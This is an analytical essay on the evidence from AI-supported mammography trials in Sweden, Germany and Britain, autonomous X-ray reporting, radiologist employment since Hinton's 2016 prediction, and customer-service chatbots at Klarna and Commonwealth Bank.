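The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial ran within the ordinary screening service at four sites in south-west Sweden. From April 2021 to December 2022, after staff had taken each woman's scan, a computer randomly assigned it to one of two groups. Only 172 of the 106,106 women who came for screening opted out.

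In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of scans would get each score. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read scans scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 or more, they first read the scan on their own, then switched on marks showing where the program had found something suspicious. They were told to recall women whose scans were in the top 1% of risk, unless the program had made an obvious mistake. A radiologist made every final decision. The same 16 radiologists read scans from both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read.

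The scores sorted the scans well. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 208 of the 244 cancers found were in the 7% of scans that scored 10, and six were in the 30,464 scans that scored 7 or less.

The researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women, when they could halt the trial if radiologists in the AI group were finding only 3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of the usual 5. The radiologists found 6.1 per 1,000, so the trial continued. Lång and colleagues published the results of this check in August 2023. Radiologists found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without, a ratio of 1.2 (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.5). The difference fell just short of statistical significance.

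Two later papers covered all the women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported on detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported on interval cancers.

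| | With AI (53,043 women) | Two readers, no AI (52,872 women) | Ratio of rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 (44.2% fewer) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Invasive cancers | 270 | 217 | 1.24 (1.04–1.48) |
| In situ cancers (not yet spreading into nearby tissue) | 68 | 45 | 1.51 (1.03–2.19) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
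| False positives | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

The case for AI support rests on the first two rows. With it, radiologists found 29% more cancers while doing 44% fewer readings, and they sent only seven more healthy women for further tests.

The result for interval cancers is harder to interpret. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more of them in return for the saved work. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18% more, so the AI-supported method narrowly met that limit. The trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the difference was 11 cancers, which chance could easily produce. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reproduces The Lancet's press text, which says AI cut them by 12%.

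Because the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Radiologists using AI found 76 more at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the AI group over the next two years. Some of the remaining 65 may be due to chance. The others would either have been found at a later screening or never have troubled the woman, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. The evidence on which is more common is mixed. AI support did not increase detection of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, and radiologists using it found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 without it. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, which usually grow slowly. If AI mainly leads to earlier diagnosis, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers at their next screening.

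The same problem affects the headline figure for sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught. It was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Finding harmless cancers raises that share just as finding dangerous ones does.

### Half a million German scans

MASAI tested one program with one make of X-ray machine, and radiologists at a single unit, most of them experienced, read all the scans. The German PRAIM study is much broader. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women, 119 radiologists, 12 sites and machines from five manufacturers. The research team included staff of Vara, which makes the software.

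Two radiologists still read each scan. If they chose to use Vara's viewer, it labelled the least suspicious scans "normal". It also showed an alert marking the suspicious area when a radiologist judged a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, and 204 of the women concerned had cancer.

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 2.5% lower with AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

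The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists decided scan by scan whether to open the AI viewer, so the scans were not assigned at random. The software scored every scan in the background, and it rated 59% of those in the AI group as normal, against 53% in the control group, which shows that radiologists tended to use AI on the easier scans. Before adjustment, the detection rate with AI was only about 8% higher, and recalls were 16% higher rather than slightly lower. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this selection by weighting the scans according to which pair of radiologists had read them and how the software had rated them.

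That correction is sensible, but it can only adjust for differences that the researchers recorded. If a radiologist opened the AI viewer because a scan looked odd in a way the software's rating missed, the two groups would still differ. The team ran a check in which AI should have had no effect and found an increase of only 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. A hidden bias of 10% falls within that range and would account for more than half of the reported gain. MASAI avoided this problem because a computer assigned the groups at random.

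Most of the extra cancers found in MASAI were invasive. PRAIM found about one extra cancer per 1,000 women, but about 0.6 per 1,000 were in situ, and the increase in invasive cancers was too small to distinguish from chance. PRAIM is good evidence that AI support works outside one Swedish clinic without a surge in recalls, but weaker evidence on how many more dangerous cancers it helps find.

### What the trial could count and truck miles can't

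A breast screening trial can record enough important events much faster than a trucking trial could. Radiologists in the control group found cancer in about one woman in 200. Heavy trucks are involved in about 1.6 deaths per 100 million miles. MASAI's main result rests on 175 interval cancers across both groups. A truck trial would have to cover about 11 billion miles, half of them driverless, to record 175 deaths. Aurora's planned fleet of 200 trucks would need about 120 years to drive the driverless half.

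A trucking company could assign loads at random to driverless and human-driven trucks on the same route, which would make the comparison fair. The trial would give useful results on injuries and hard braking, but it would take far too long to measure deaths.

MASAI didn't measure deaths either. Breast cancer can take many years to kill, so the researchers used the number of cancers detected, and later the number of interval cancers, as proxies for mortality. Such proxies can mislead. Lång and colleagues note that radiologists detect more cancers with tomosynthesis, a form of three-dimensional mammography, but nobody has convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers. Regulators who treat fewer minor truck crashes as a sign of fewer deaths make a similar assumption, with less research behind it.

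The women could also refuse, which motorists beside a driverless truck can't.

MASAI took four years and nine months from the first woman's enrolment to the last main paper. Recruitment took 20 months, follow-up another 24, and the cancer registry needed about six more months to catch up. By then the tested version of Transpara was out of date. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian screening data, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version in MASAI. The newer version did no better on interval cancers. The Swedish team has stored its mammograms so that it can run later versions on them. This is much quicker than another trial, but it can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

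### Britain starts again

Britain's trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), began in Cambridgeshire on 23 November 2026 and has not reported results. Its ISRCTN register entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), describes a plan to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres. The trial randomly assigns each clinic day to one of three groups. In the first, two people read each scan without AI. In the second, AI replaces the second reader. In the third, AI sorts scans for one or two readers, much as in Sweden. The researchers will look for at least one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, a target they took from MASAI, and will accept no more than two extra recalls per 1,000.

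EDITH fills gaps in the evidence by comparing several companies' products and by testing them in Britain, where women have three years between screenings and a missed cancer has longer to grow. But the trial is late. BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* gave April 2025 as the expected start. The ethics committee approved the study that November, and the first centre opened 19 months behind the original date. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial will run for three years. The researchers will do the main analysis before they have counted interval cancers, and they could not finish a full three-year count before about the end of 2032.

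A separate British study of 175,000 women, led by Imperial College London with Google among its partners, had more mixed results than MASAI. MedImaging's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload* reports that the AI recalled more women than human readers, even after adjustment. The researchers also used the AI to settle disagreements between readers for 50,000 women, which no one had reported trying before. It did about as well as the human arbitrators and reduced the total workload.

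### What the wait cost

About 2.1 million women attend breast screening in Britain each year, and screening prevents about 1,300 deaths, according to Cambridge University figures reported by the Xinhua news agency (张, 2026, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*). If AI support helped detect 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, as in Sweden's MASAI trial, the British programme would find nearly 3,000 more cancers at screening every year. MASAI's confidence interval gives a range of 900 to 5,300, and PRAIM's rate gives 2,100. Without AI, women would learn of most of these cancers later, at the next screening or when they noticed a lump, and would never learn of some.

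The number of deaths is much less certain. If finding the extra cancers prevented as many deaths per cancer as screening does now, a year's wait would lead to about 380 more deaths, within the range of 155 to 670 a year for delaying driverless trucks in the United States. The 380 figure is probably too high, because the extra cancers were mostly small and many would still be curable at the next screening round.

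Suppose Britain had adopted AI in 2021, when there were only retrospective studies, and the software had added nothing. Most scans would have lost their second reader, and at 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, Britain would have missed up to 920 more cancers a year. If the software had worked as well as it later did in Sweden, Britain would have found 3,000 more a year. Adopting it was therefore worth the risk if the chance of success was better than about one in four, and many people in the field would have put it higher than that.

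But this sum assumes that the country would notice a failure and reverse it, and earlier software gives reason to doubt that. Computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious spots on mammograms, went on sale in the United States in 1998. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began paying extra for it, and within about ten years clinics were using it on most American screening mammograms. Lång and colleagues cite work by Fenton and colleagues, who found that detection of in situ cancers rose by 34% after clinics adopted the software (p = 0.09), with no matching rise in invasive cancers. Other studies found more false positives and higher costs. Lång and colleagues conclude that its use in screening "could ultimately not be justified", but by then clinics had bought the machines and insurers were paying for them.

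MASAI's first report, in August 2023, looked similar. Of the 41 extra cancers in the AI group, 22 were in situ, so a cautious reader could fairly have suspected that the newer software had the old problem. The full results 18 months later largely answered that suspicion, because 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive. In a programme the size of Britain's, using AI during those 18 months would have led to about 4,500 earlier diagnoses. Using it for another year, while the trial established that interval cancers had probably not risen by more than 18%, would have added about 3,000 more.

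Whether the wait was worth that loss depends on how bad the alternative was, and the case for waiting gets weaker with each result. Waiting for the full detection figures seems right, given what had happened with computer-aided detection. After February 2025, a programme with the same machines and software as Sweden's had good reason to start, while monitoring its own interval cancers. EDITH's 19-month delay is the hardest to defend, since perhaps 4,700 women missed an earlier diagnosis and the delay produced no data on the women screened in the meantime. The true loss is smaller, because Britain could not realistically have switched its whole service in April 2025.

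Most of the women who would miss an earlier diagnosis during a trial like EDITH are outside the trial. At the Swedish rate, the 220,000 women in its control group would miss about 300 earlier diagnoses, while the more than five and a half million women Britain will screen outside the trial over the same three years would miss about 8,000. The programme screens 660,000 women every four months, so a shortage of participants can't explain why EDITH needs three years. It probably needs that long to connect the software to each centre's equipment and train the centre's readers. Adding centres faster, while still randomly choosing which clinic days use AI, would bring both the benefit and the evidence sooner.

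### Who holds the gate

Transpara and Vara both carry the CE mark, which allows a company to sell a medical device in Europe, so product regulators were not holding them back. The organisations that run screening decide whether to use them, and guideline bodies decide how many people must look at each scan. Germany's programme has a binding national guideline, and two radiologists read every scan independently. In PRAIM, AI could therefore shorten readings but not reduce their number. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans labelled normal and 67 seconds on the rest.

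Sweden's researchers had more freedom. With approval from the national ethics authority, the regional programme let them drop the second reader for 92% of scans in the AI group. They still kept one radiologist on every scan, partly because a doctor's final decision satisfies existing medical law, whereas the legal position of software that reads alone is unclear. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans that the software called normal, detection in the AI group would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, so the extra cancers found by requiring a human reader may not justify the extra work. EDITH has at least one human read every scan and at least two make the final decision on a suspicious one. According to 张, the health service will change its practice only if the evidence shows that reading with AI is as safe and effective as the present system.

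Expert opinion has moved towards adoption. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* acknowledges that the 12% fall in interval cancers was not significant, but still concludes that the trial confirms a role for AI-supported reading.

None of these bodies set its pace to protect radiologists' jobs. When the subject came up, it was usually as a reason to go faster. The Royal College of Radiologists, Britain's professional body for radiologists, called on the country to "urgently embrace" AI because the health service has too few radiologists. In the Lancet press text that ecancer carried, Jessie Gommers, first author of the 2026 paper, said the results do not support replacing healthcare professionals, since each scan still needs a radiologist, but might justify using AI to relieve the pressure on them. Radiologists could welcome AI because they had other patients waiting.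 A trade union of truck drivers facing a 44% cut in driving hours would be unlikely to respond in this way.

The time at stake is also small. The Swedish team didn't time the radiologists or track what they did with the hours they saved. Assuming 50 scans an hour, Lång and colleagues estimated that AI saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work over the first 80,000 women. At the same rate, cutting 44% of the readings in Britain would save about 37,000 hours a year, or roughly 20 full-time posts. The British government hopes to free hundreds of radiologists for other patients, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Major AI breast cancer trial set to begin in England*. That may be true, but if 500 people shared the saving, each would gain about an hour and a half a week.

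IET's *Major UK study shows clinicians and AI working together to cut breast* puts the UK's shortfall at almost 2,000 radiologists, about a hundred times as many as the software would free. The Royal College of Radiologists' response to EDITH's launch, *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, welcomed the trial but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

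## Radiologists' jobs since the 2016 forecast of their replacement

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, Britain is short of almost 2,000 radiologists.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, later distinguished Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton was speaking within his own field when he predicted that software would take over diagnosis from images. Whether to stop training radiologists also depended on hospitals, insurers, patients and the law, which he knew much less about.

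Hinton revised the forecast in May 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most scans together, with radiologists "a whole lot more efficient". That efficiency could still reduce the number of radiologists needed.

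### Ten years of hiring

Most of the American figures below come from *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The numbers of training places and AI products come from *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa).

| United States | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Active radiologists | | Up about 10% in ten years |
| Training places offered | 1,208 in 2025, a record | Up 4% in a year |
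| Average pay | $571,000 in 2025 | Up 9% in a year |
| Job postings | 7,469 in May 2026 | 1,470 of them open for over 60 days |
| Caseload | | Up 25% from 2018 to early 2025 |
| Radiology AI products cleared by the FDA | Over 700 by September 2025 | |

Some employers have added radiologists much faster than the country as a whole. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has about 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The American College of Radiology (ACR), the profession's main body in the United States, expects the national supply to grow by 26% over 30 years, or less than 1% a year.

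In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' workforce census put the shortfall of radiologists at 29% in 2024 and forecast 39% by 2029, because demand for scans is growing faster than the workforce.

Radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners, are scarce too. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 of them, roughly 600 fewer than is normal for a labour market of its size, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026).

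### Why the work did not run out

Mousa cites a study that followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 and found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising the doctors who had ordered them, teaching, and checking that each patient was getting the right kind of scan. If software did all the reading and nothing else changed, about a third fewer radiologists could handle the same number of patients, and imaging would have to grow by 56% to keep everyone employed. The range of radiologists' duties therefore explains why the occupation would survive, but not why it grew.

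The 36% figure is also old and comes from hospital staff. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded the software company Rad AI, used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift. Over ten hours, that is one every three or four minutes, which leaves little time for anything else. Software that reads well would threaten that kind of job far more.

A second explanation is that people order more scans when reading them gets cheaper and faster. The best evidence comes from the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year of the change. In American emergency departments, the median wait for an X-ray report on a discharged patient fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors began ordering scans they would once have thought too slow to be useful, and imaging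 per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs.

Scanners also got faster in those years, so digital images were not the only cause. AI probably accounts for little of the recent growth in caseloads. One 2024 investigation estimated that only 48% of American radiologists used AI, and in a 2025 survey only 19% of respondents who had begun piloting or using it in radiology reported a high degree of success. An ageing population and wider health insurance are more likely causes. Whatever the cause, extra scans create work for radiologists only as long as a radiologist has to look at each one.

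The tools were also weaker than their test scores suggested. Most answer one question about one type of scan, such as whether a chest CT shows lung nodules. Products for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60% of the total but cover a minority of American imaging. Of the products that reported their test sites in 2024, 38% had been tested at a single hospital, and accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a new one. Differences in scanners and record-keeping cause part of the drop. One radiologist told Mousa about a tool that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding because of the bright streaks they leave on the image.

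### What more general models change

Newer systems weaken the argument about narrow tools more than they weaken the others. That argument was already partly out of date in Europe, where ChestEye, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has been approved since 2019 to detect 75 findings on chest X-rays. In the United States, the FDA gave "breakthrough" status in June 2026 to Aidoc software that would draft preliminary chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, 2026). In September it cleared a chest X-ray tool built on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). In November Harrison.ai announced that its report-drafting product had also received breakthrough status (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA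 Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

Breakthrough status speeds up a model's review but does not authorize its sale, and it does not show whether the model will stay accurate at a new hospital. Training on scans from many hospitals should help, but only tests at new hospitals can show how much.

A system that drafts whole reports also takes over some of the writing, and one that could check orders and answer routine questions from other doctors would take over some of the 64% of the job that isn't reading scans. With such systems in use, only growing demand and the rules that require a doctor would still protect radiologists' jobs.

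Medicare and Medicaid, America's public insurance schemes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. The FDA asks makers of assistive software to show that their products match those already on the market. Software that works without a doctor must also detect and reject scans it can't handle. IDx-DR, which has examined retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a doctor since 2018, accepts only adults not previously diagnosed with the condition and stops if glare or poor focus spoils the picture.

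Malpractice insurers are wary too. Many policies now cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer, Berkley, has a clause called the "Absolute AI Exclusion". Digital Diagnostics, which sells IDx-DR, addresses this by promising to pay for damage that its software's errors cause when a clinic follows the instructions. Insurers' caution is reasonable because a software fault can harm patients at every hospital that uses the product, while a radiologist's bad habit harms only that radiologist's patients. Good evidence on accuracy could change insurers' minds, but a payment rule that requires a physician's signature would still apply however good the software became.

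A doctor's signature is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. In a 2004 trial, 20 breast-screening specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a second group who read the same films without prompts found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers the software had missed, apparently because many doctors took the absence of a prompt as reassurance. Wu (2026) applies this lesson to teaching in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, arguing that doctors can safely hand over a task only if they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong.

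### Software that reports alone

In autonomous reading, an AI system reports on a medical image without a radiologist looking at it. Europe has allowed this for some chest X-rays since March 2022, when Oxipit's ChestLink received a CE mark. ChestLink looks for X-rays that are almost certainly normal, reports on those, and leaves the rest to radiologists.

The largest test of ChestLink so far compared it with clinicians' reports on 82,761 British chest X-rays, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. Clinicians had called 37,048 of the X-rays normal. ChestLink passed 9,821 as normal, equal to 27% of that number but only 12% of all the X-rays. Clinicians had reported an abnormality in 426 of those 9,821, and the researchers judged 15 of these clinically significant, or about one in every 650 X-rays passed. Because the clinicians' reports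 served as the standard, the test couldn't detect abnormalities that both the clinicians and the software had missed.

A Danish study, which AuntMinnie also covered, used a better standard. Two chest radiologists, with a third to settle disagreements, read the X-rays of 1,529 patients from the Copenhagen region without seeing ChestLink's results. They judged 429 normal, and ChestLink classified 120 of those as normal, about the same share as in Britain.

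Other products pass a larger share of X-rays without a radiologist. The review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found that such software handled 42.3% of X-rays on average and caught 97.8% of the abnormal ones. Radiologists in other studies caught between 53.6% and 95.5%, depending on their experience and the disease. Out of 40,000 abnormal X-rays, the software would miss 880 and a radiologist at the top of that range would miss 1,800. The comparison favors the software because its makers set it to pass an X-ray only when its confidence is very high, so it sends many healthy people's images to a radiologist. That setting is right for a program meant only to remove the easy cases.

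ChestLink has so far removed little of radiologists' work. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, which uses it, does about 137,000 radiological examinations a year, including about 23,000 chest X-rays, according to Oxipit. If ChestLink passed 12% of these X-rays, as in Britain, it would remove some 2,700 examinations, or 2% of the total, and they would be among the quickest to read. Adoption has been slow too. Norway's first pilot began in June 2025, more than three years after the CE mark, according to Oxipit (2025). In April 2026, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, were still asking whether Britain could let AI report these X-rays without human review.

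Breast screening offers a larger saving, because about 97% of mammograms are normal. In September 2026 Vara, whose software radiologists used in Germany's large screening study, won the first European certificate for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that radiologists still read every scan in the German study, so it did not test this use. Whether any screening programme adopts it will depend on national guidelines.

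Vara's certificate comes with a monitoring system that tracks each site's equipment, recall rate and cancer detection rate, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if the numbers fall outside set limits. California can similarly shrink a truck company's fleet, but officials have to decide to do so. Both safeguards depend on how quickly problems show up in the data. At a detection rate of six cancers per 1,000 women, a site would need about 4,000 screenings just to have a 50% chance of distinguishing a one-third fall in detection from random variation. A clinic that screens 100 women a day would take about two months to reach that number.

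### The hospital chiefs and the radiologists

Some employers of radiologists have pressed for wider use of AI. In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, told a forum that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if the hospitals took on the regulatory challenge. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* reports that under his plan, AI would read mammograms first and radiologists would check the ones it found abnormal. Katz said this would save money and widen access to screening. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital that serves many poor patients, called the idea a "game-changer".

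David Lubarsky, head of a hospital network north of the city, said that his network's AI was wrong in only about 3 of every 10,000 negative results for women who aren't at high risk. In the control group of the Swedish trial, about 67 women in 10,000 had a cancer found at screening or in the next two years, so a program that called every mammogram normal would be right 99.3% of the time. Even after two radiologists had read the scans, about 18 women in 10,000 developed an interval cancer, so Lubarsky's figure probably leaves out cancers that appear later. According to Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, he later said that others had misrepresented his position and that he had meant only low-risk patients with essentially negative scans.

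Radiologists replied angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, said AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". Doctors Council (2026), the union for doctors in Katz's hospitals, said it welcomed technology that strengthened physicians' judgment without replacing it. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*.

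Suhail's claim is too broad, because the German data suggest that few cancers would be missed if no radiologist read the mammograms the software rates most likely to be normal. Katz's claim is also too broad, because good results on mammograms are not evidence that software can read abdominal CT scans, which can show dozens of unrelated diseases.

State lawmakers have not settled on how to regulate health AI. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that they introduced more than 280 health AI bills in the first half of 2026 and had enacted 33 by the end of July. An Iowa bill would license autonomous AI providers, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR tracks wave of state radiology AI legislation*, and a California bill would require providers to disclose their use of AI and would strengthen accountability for harm. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner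 that nobody knows whether 95% accuracy, or 80%, is good enough for a high-risk use. Without an agreed number, a state can't set an accuracy requirement that a company could meet by showing its results.

### Did the profession protect itself?

A less flattering account of the past decade is that radiologists kept their jobs because the rules reserve the work for them, leaving patients with longer waits and more expensive care. Radiologists are a small, well-paid and well-organised group, the kind that Olson expected to lobby successfully. According to Imaging Technology News (2026), the ACR also opposes letting human professionals who aren't physicians read scans, so its objection to other readers doesn't depend on doubts about software. With nearly 1,500 American jobs unfilled for more than two months, some patients surely wait longer for results than they need to.

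The evidence for the first half of the decade, though, fits this account badly. American radiologists readily took up computer-aided detection when Medicare paid them extra to use it, and Medicare ended the payment in 2018 after the software disappointed. European hospitals short of radiologists have been slow to use ChestLink even though its certificate allows them to, which counts against the account too.

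The account is more persuasive now for mammograms, since the Swedish and German results are out and Europe has certified software to report normal scans alone. In the United States, Medicare's payment rule still requires a physician to read even the mammograms that software rates most likely to be normal. Each year that Medicare keeps this rule without reviewing the evidence again, it becomes harder to blame weak software for the harm to patients. In December 2026 the ACR launched a scheme to accredit radiology facilities for how they choose, run and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). Accreditation could make hospitals safer places to try autonomous reading, or it could give the profession another way to control how fast AI is adopted.

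### If hospitals had taken the advice

If American hospitals had stopped taking radiology trainees for five years from 2017, the country would now have, or soon have, 5,500 fewer radiologists, based on about 1,100 training places a year. The workforce is roughly 40,000 and grew by fewer than 4,000 over the past decade, so it would have shrunk while caseloads rose by a quarter. Hospitals couldn't have replaced the missing radiologists quickly, because training takes five or six years after medical school. A confident forecast can do some of this harm even without an official cut. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, worries that talk of replacement will put medical students off the specialty and make the shortage worse.

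If Hinton had been right, continuing to train radiologists would have left several thousand doctors in a declining specialty. That would have been expensive and miserable for them, but they would still have been doctors, and hospitals could have retrained many of them. When a forecast is this uncertain, it makes sense to risk the mistake that is easier to undo.

The same uncertainty weakens the case for slowing a technology to save jobs. A regulator who believed Hinton in 2016 and held back imaging software for ten years would have protected radiologists from layoffs that did not happen. Patients would have lost whatever benefit the software brought, including the extra cancers detected in Sweden. Forecasts of truck drivers' job losses also vary widely and deserve similar caution.

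The survival of radiologists' jobs should reassure other workers only if they have the same protection. Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine, arguing that their survival should reassure everyone else because their jobs were the most obviously exposed to AI. But radiologists have a medical licence, a public insurer that pays only for a physician's reading, and hospitals that can't hire enough of them. Call-centre workers have no licence, and companies get paid whether a person or a machine answers the phone.

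## Customer service: rollout with no safety permit

In the United States, Europe and Australia, a company can release a chatbot to all its customers at any time, without an authority examining it first. By contrast, California's DMV has to approve a driverless truck, and a European body has to certify software that writes X-ray reports on its own. The EU's AI Act requires chatbot makers to ensure people know they are talking to a machine. Otherwise, the law mostly applies after a chatbot has caused harm. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because the airline's chatbot had given wrong advice about bereavement fares.

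Because no safety permit is required, the firm alone decides how fast to deploy. Almost no lives depend on its choice, so the tradeoff is between shorter waits and lower costs for the service and the loss of jobs.

### Klarna and the work of 700 agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, launched an assistant built with OpenAI's models in January 2024. On 27 February, Klarna (2024) reported that in its first month the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, returned with the same problem 25% less often, and finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

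If 700 agents handled 2.3 million conversations a month, each would handle one every three minutes of the working day. An agent who chats with several customers at once could do that, so the claim is possible. But the rate may also mean many of the conversations were trivial.

The comparison of 2 minutes with 11 is harder to trust, because the assistant probably took the easier questions while the earlier average covered all of them. Suppose the easy two-thirds of questions had taken 5 minutes each and the hard third 23. The average would have been 11 minutes, but the assistant would save 3 minutes on each easy question, not 9.

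Saving 9 minutes per conversation would save customers about 4.1 million hours a year, and saving 3 minutes would save them 1.4 million. At $15 an hour, that time is worth $62 million or $21 million a year. Klarna had 150 million customers, so even the larger figure is only 41 cents each. If 700 agents on typical American call-centre pay of about $43,000 lost their jobs, they would lose between $32 million and $85 million in total. This range is based on Davis and von Wachter's estimates that displaced workers lose 1.06 years' pay when unemployment is below 5% and 2.82 years' pay when it is 8% or more. The agents' loss is counted once, but customers save time every year, so even the smaller saving would match the largest loss in about four years. Including Klarna's extra profit would shorten that period.

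This favours the assistant as long as its answers are as good as a person's. If worse answers cost customers an average of $1 per conversation, they would lose $27.6 million a year, more than the smaller estimate of the value of the time they save.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and had ended up with lower quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, through a small pilot of flexible remote work aimed at students and people in rural areas. The problem hadn't shown up in its 2024 satisfaction scores. Such scores usually come from customers who finish a chat and answer a survey, so they may miss people who gave up.

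Klarna kept the assistant running, so the many reports that called this a reversal overstated it. In November 2025 the company credited the assistant with the work of 853 agents and $60 million in savings. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski had said that Klarna's workforce was down by about 40%, partly because of AI and partly because people left during a hiring freeze, according to Sina's *瑞典金融科技公司Klarna：AI帮助公司员工人数缩减40%* (2026), a repost of the original news item. Fortune (2024) had already reported that the assistant's success was changing whom Klarna hired, which was bad news for anyone but engineers.

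Customers could complain or leave, and investors could ask questions before Klarna went public in September 2025, but only management could decide to hire people again. Most of the agents whose work the assistant took over were employed by outsourcing firms, so they had no employment contract with Klarna to enforce.

Klarna has since introduced another assistant more gradually. In November 2026 it gave a small group of early users a tool that handles shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group of Early Users*. The 2024 assistant was available in 23 markets within its first month. A tool that makes bookings can do more expensive damage than one that answers questions, which justifies a slower start.

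### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA), the country's largest bank, put a voice bot on its inquiries line in June 2025. The next month it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. The union's *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring* linked 45 of them to the bot. The other cuts included local jobs answering customers in the bank's online chat. The bank also does this work in India, where it was advertising more jobs.

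The bank said that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro. That reduction is far too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week work 1,710 hours in total, so each avoided call would have had to take about 51 minutes. Even if agents spend a third of their paid time on leave, in training or waiting for calls, each call would have had to take 34 minutes, and the calls a new bot can handle are the short ones. At ten minutes a call, 2,000 calls are about nine people's work, or perhaps 13 with the same allowance. The bank may have expected the bot to improve or had other savings in mind, but in that case it was cutting jobs based on a forecast.

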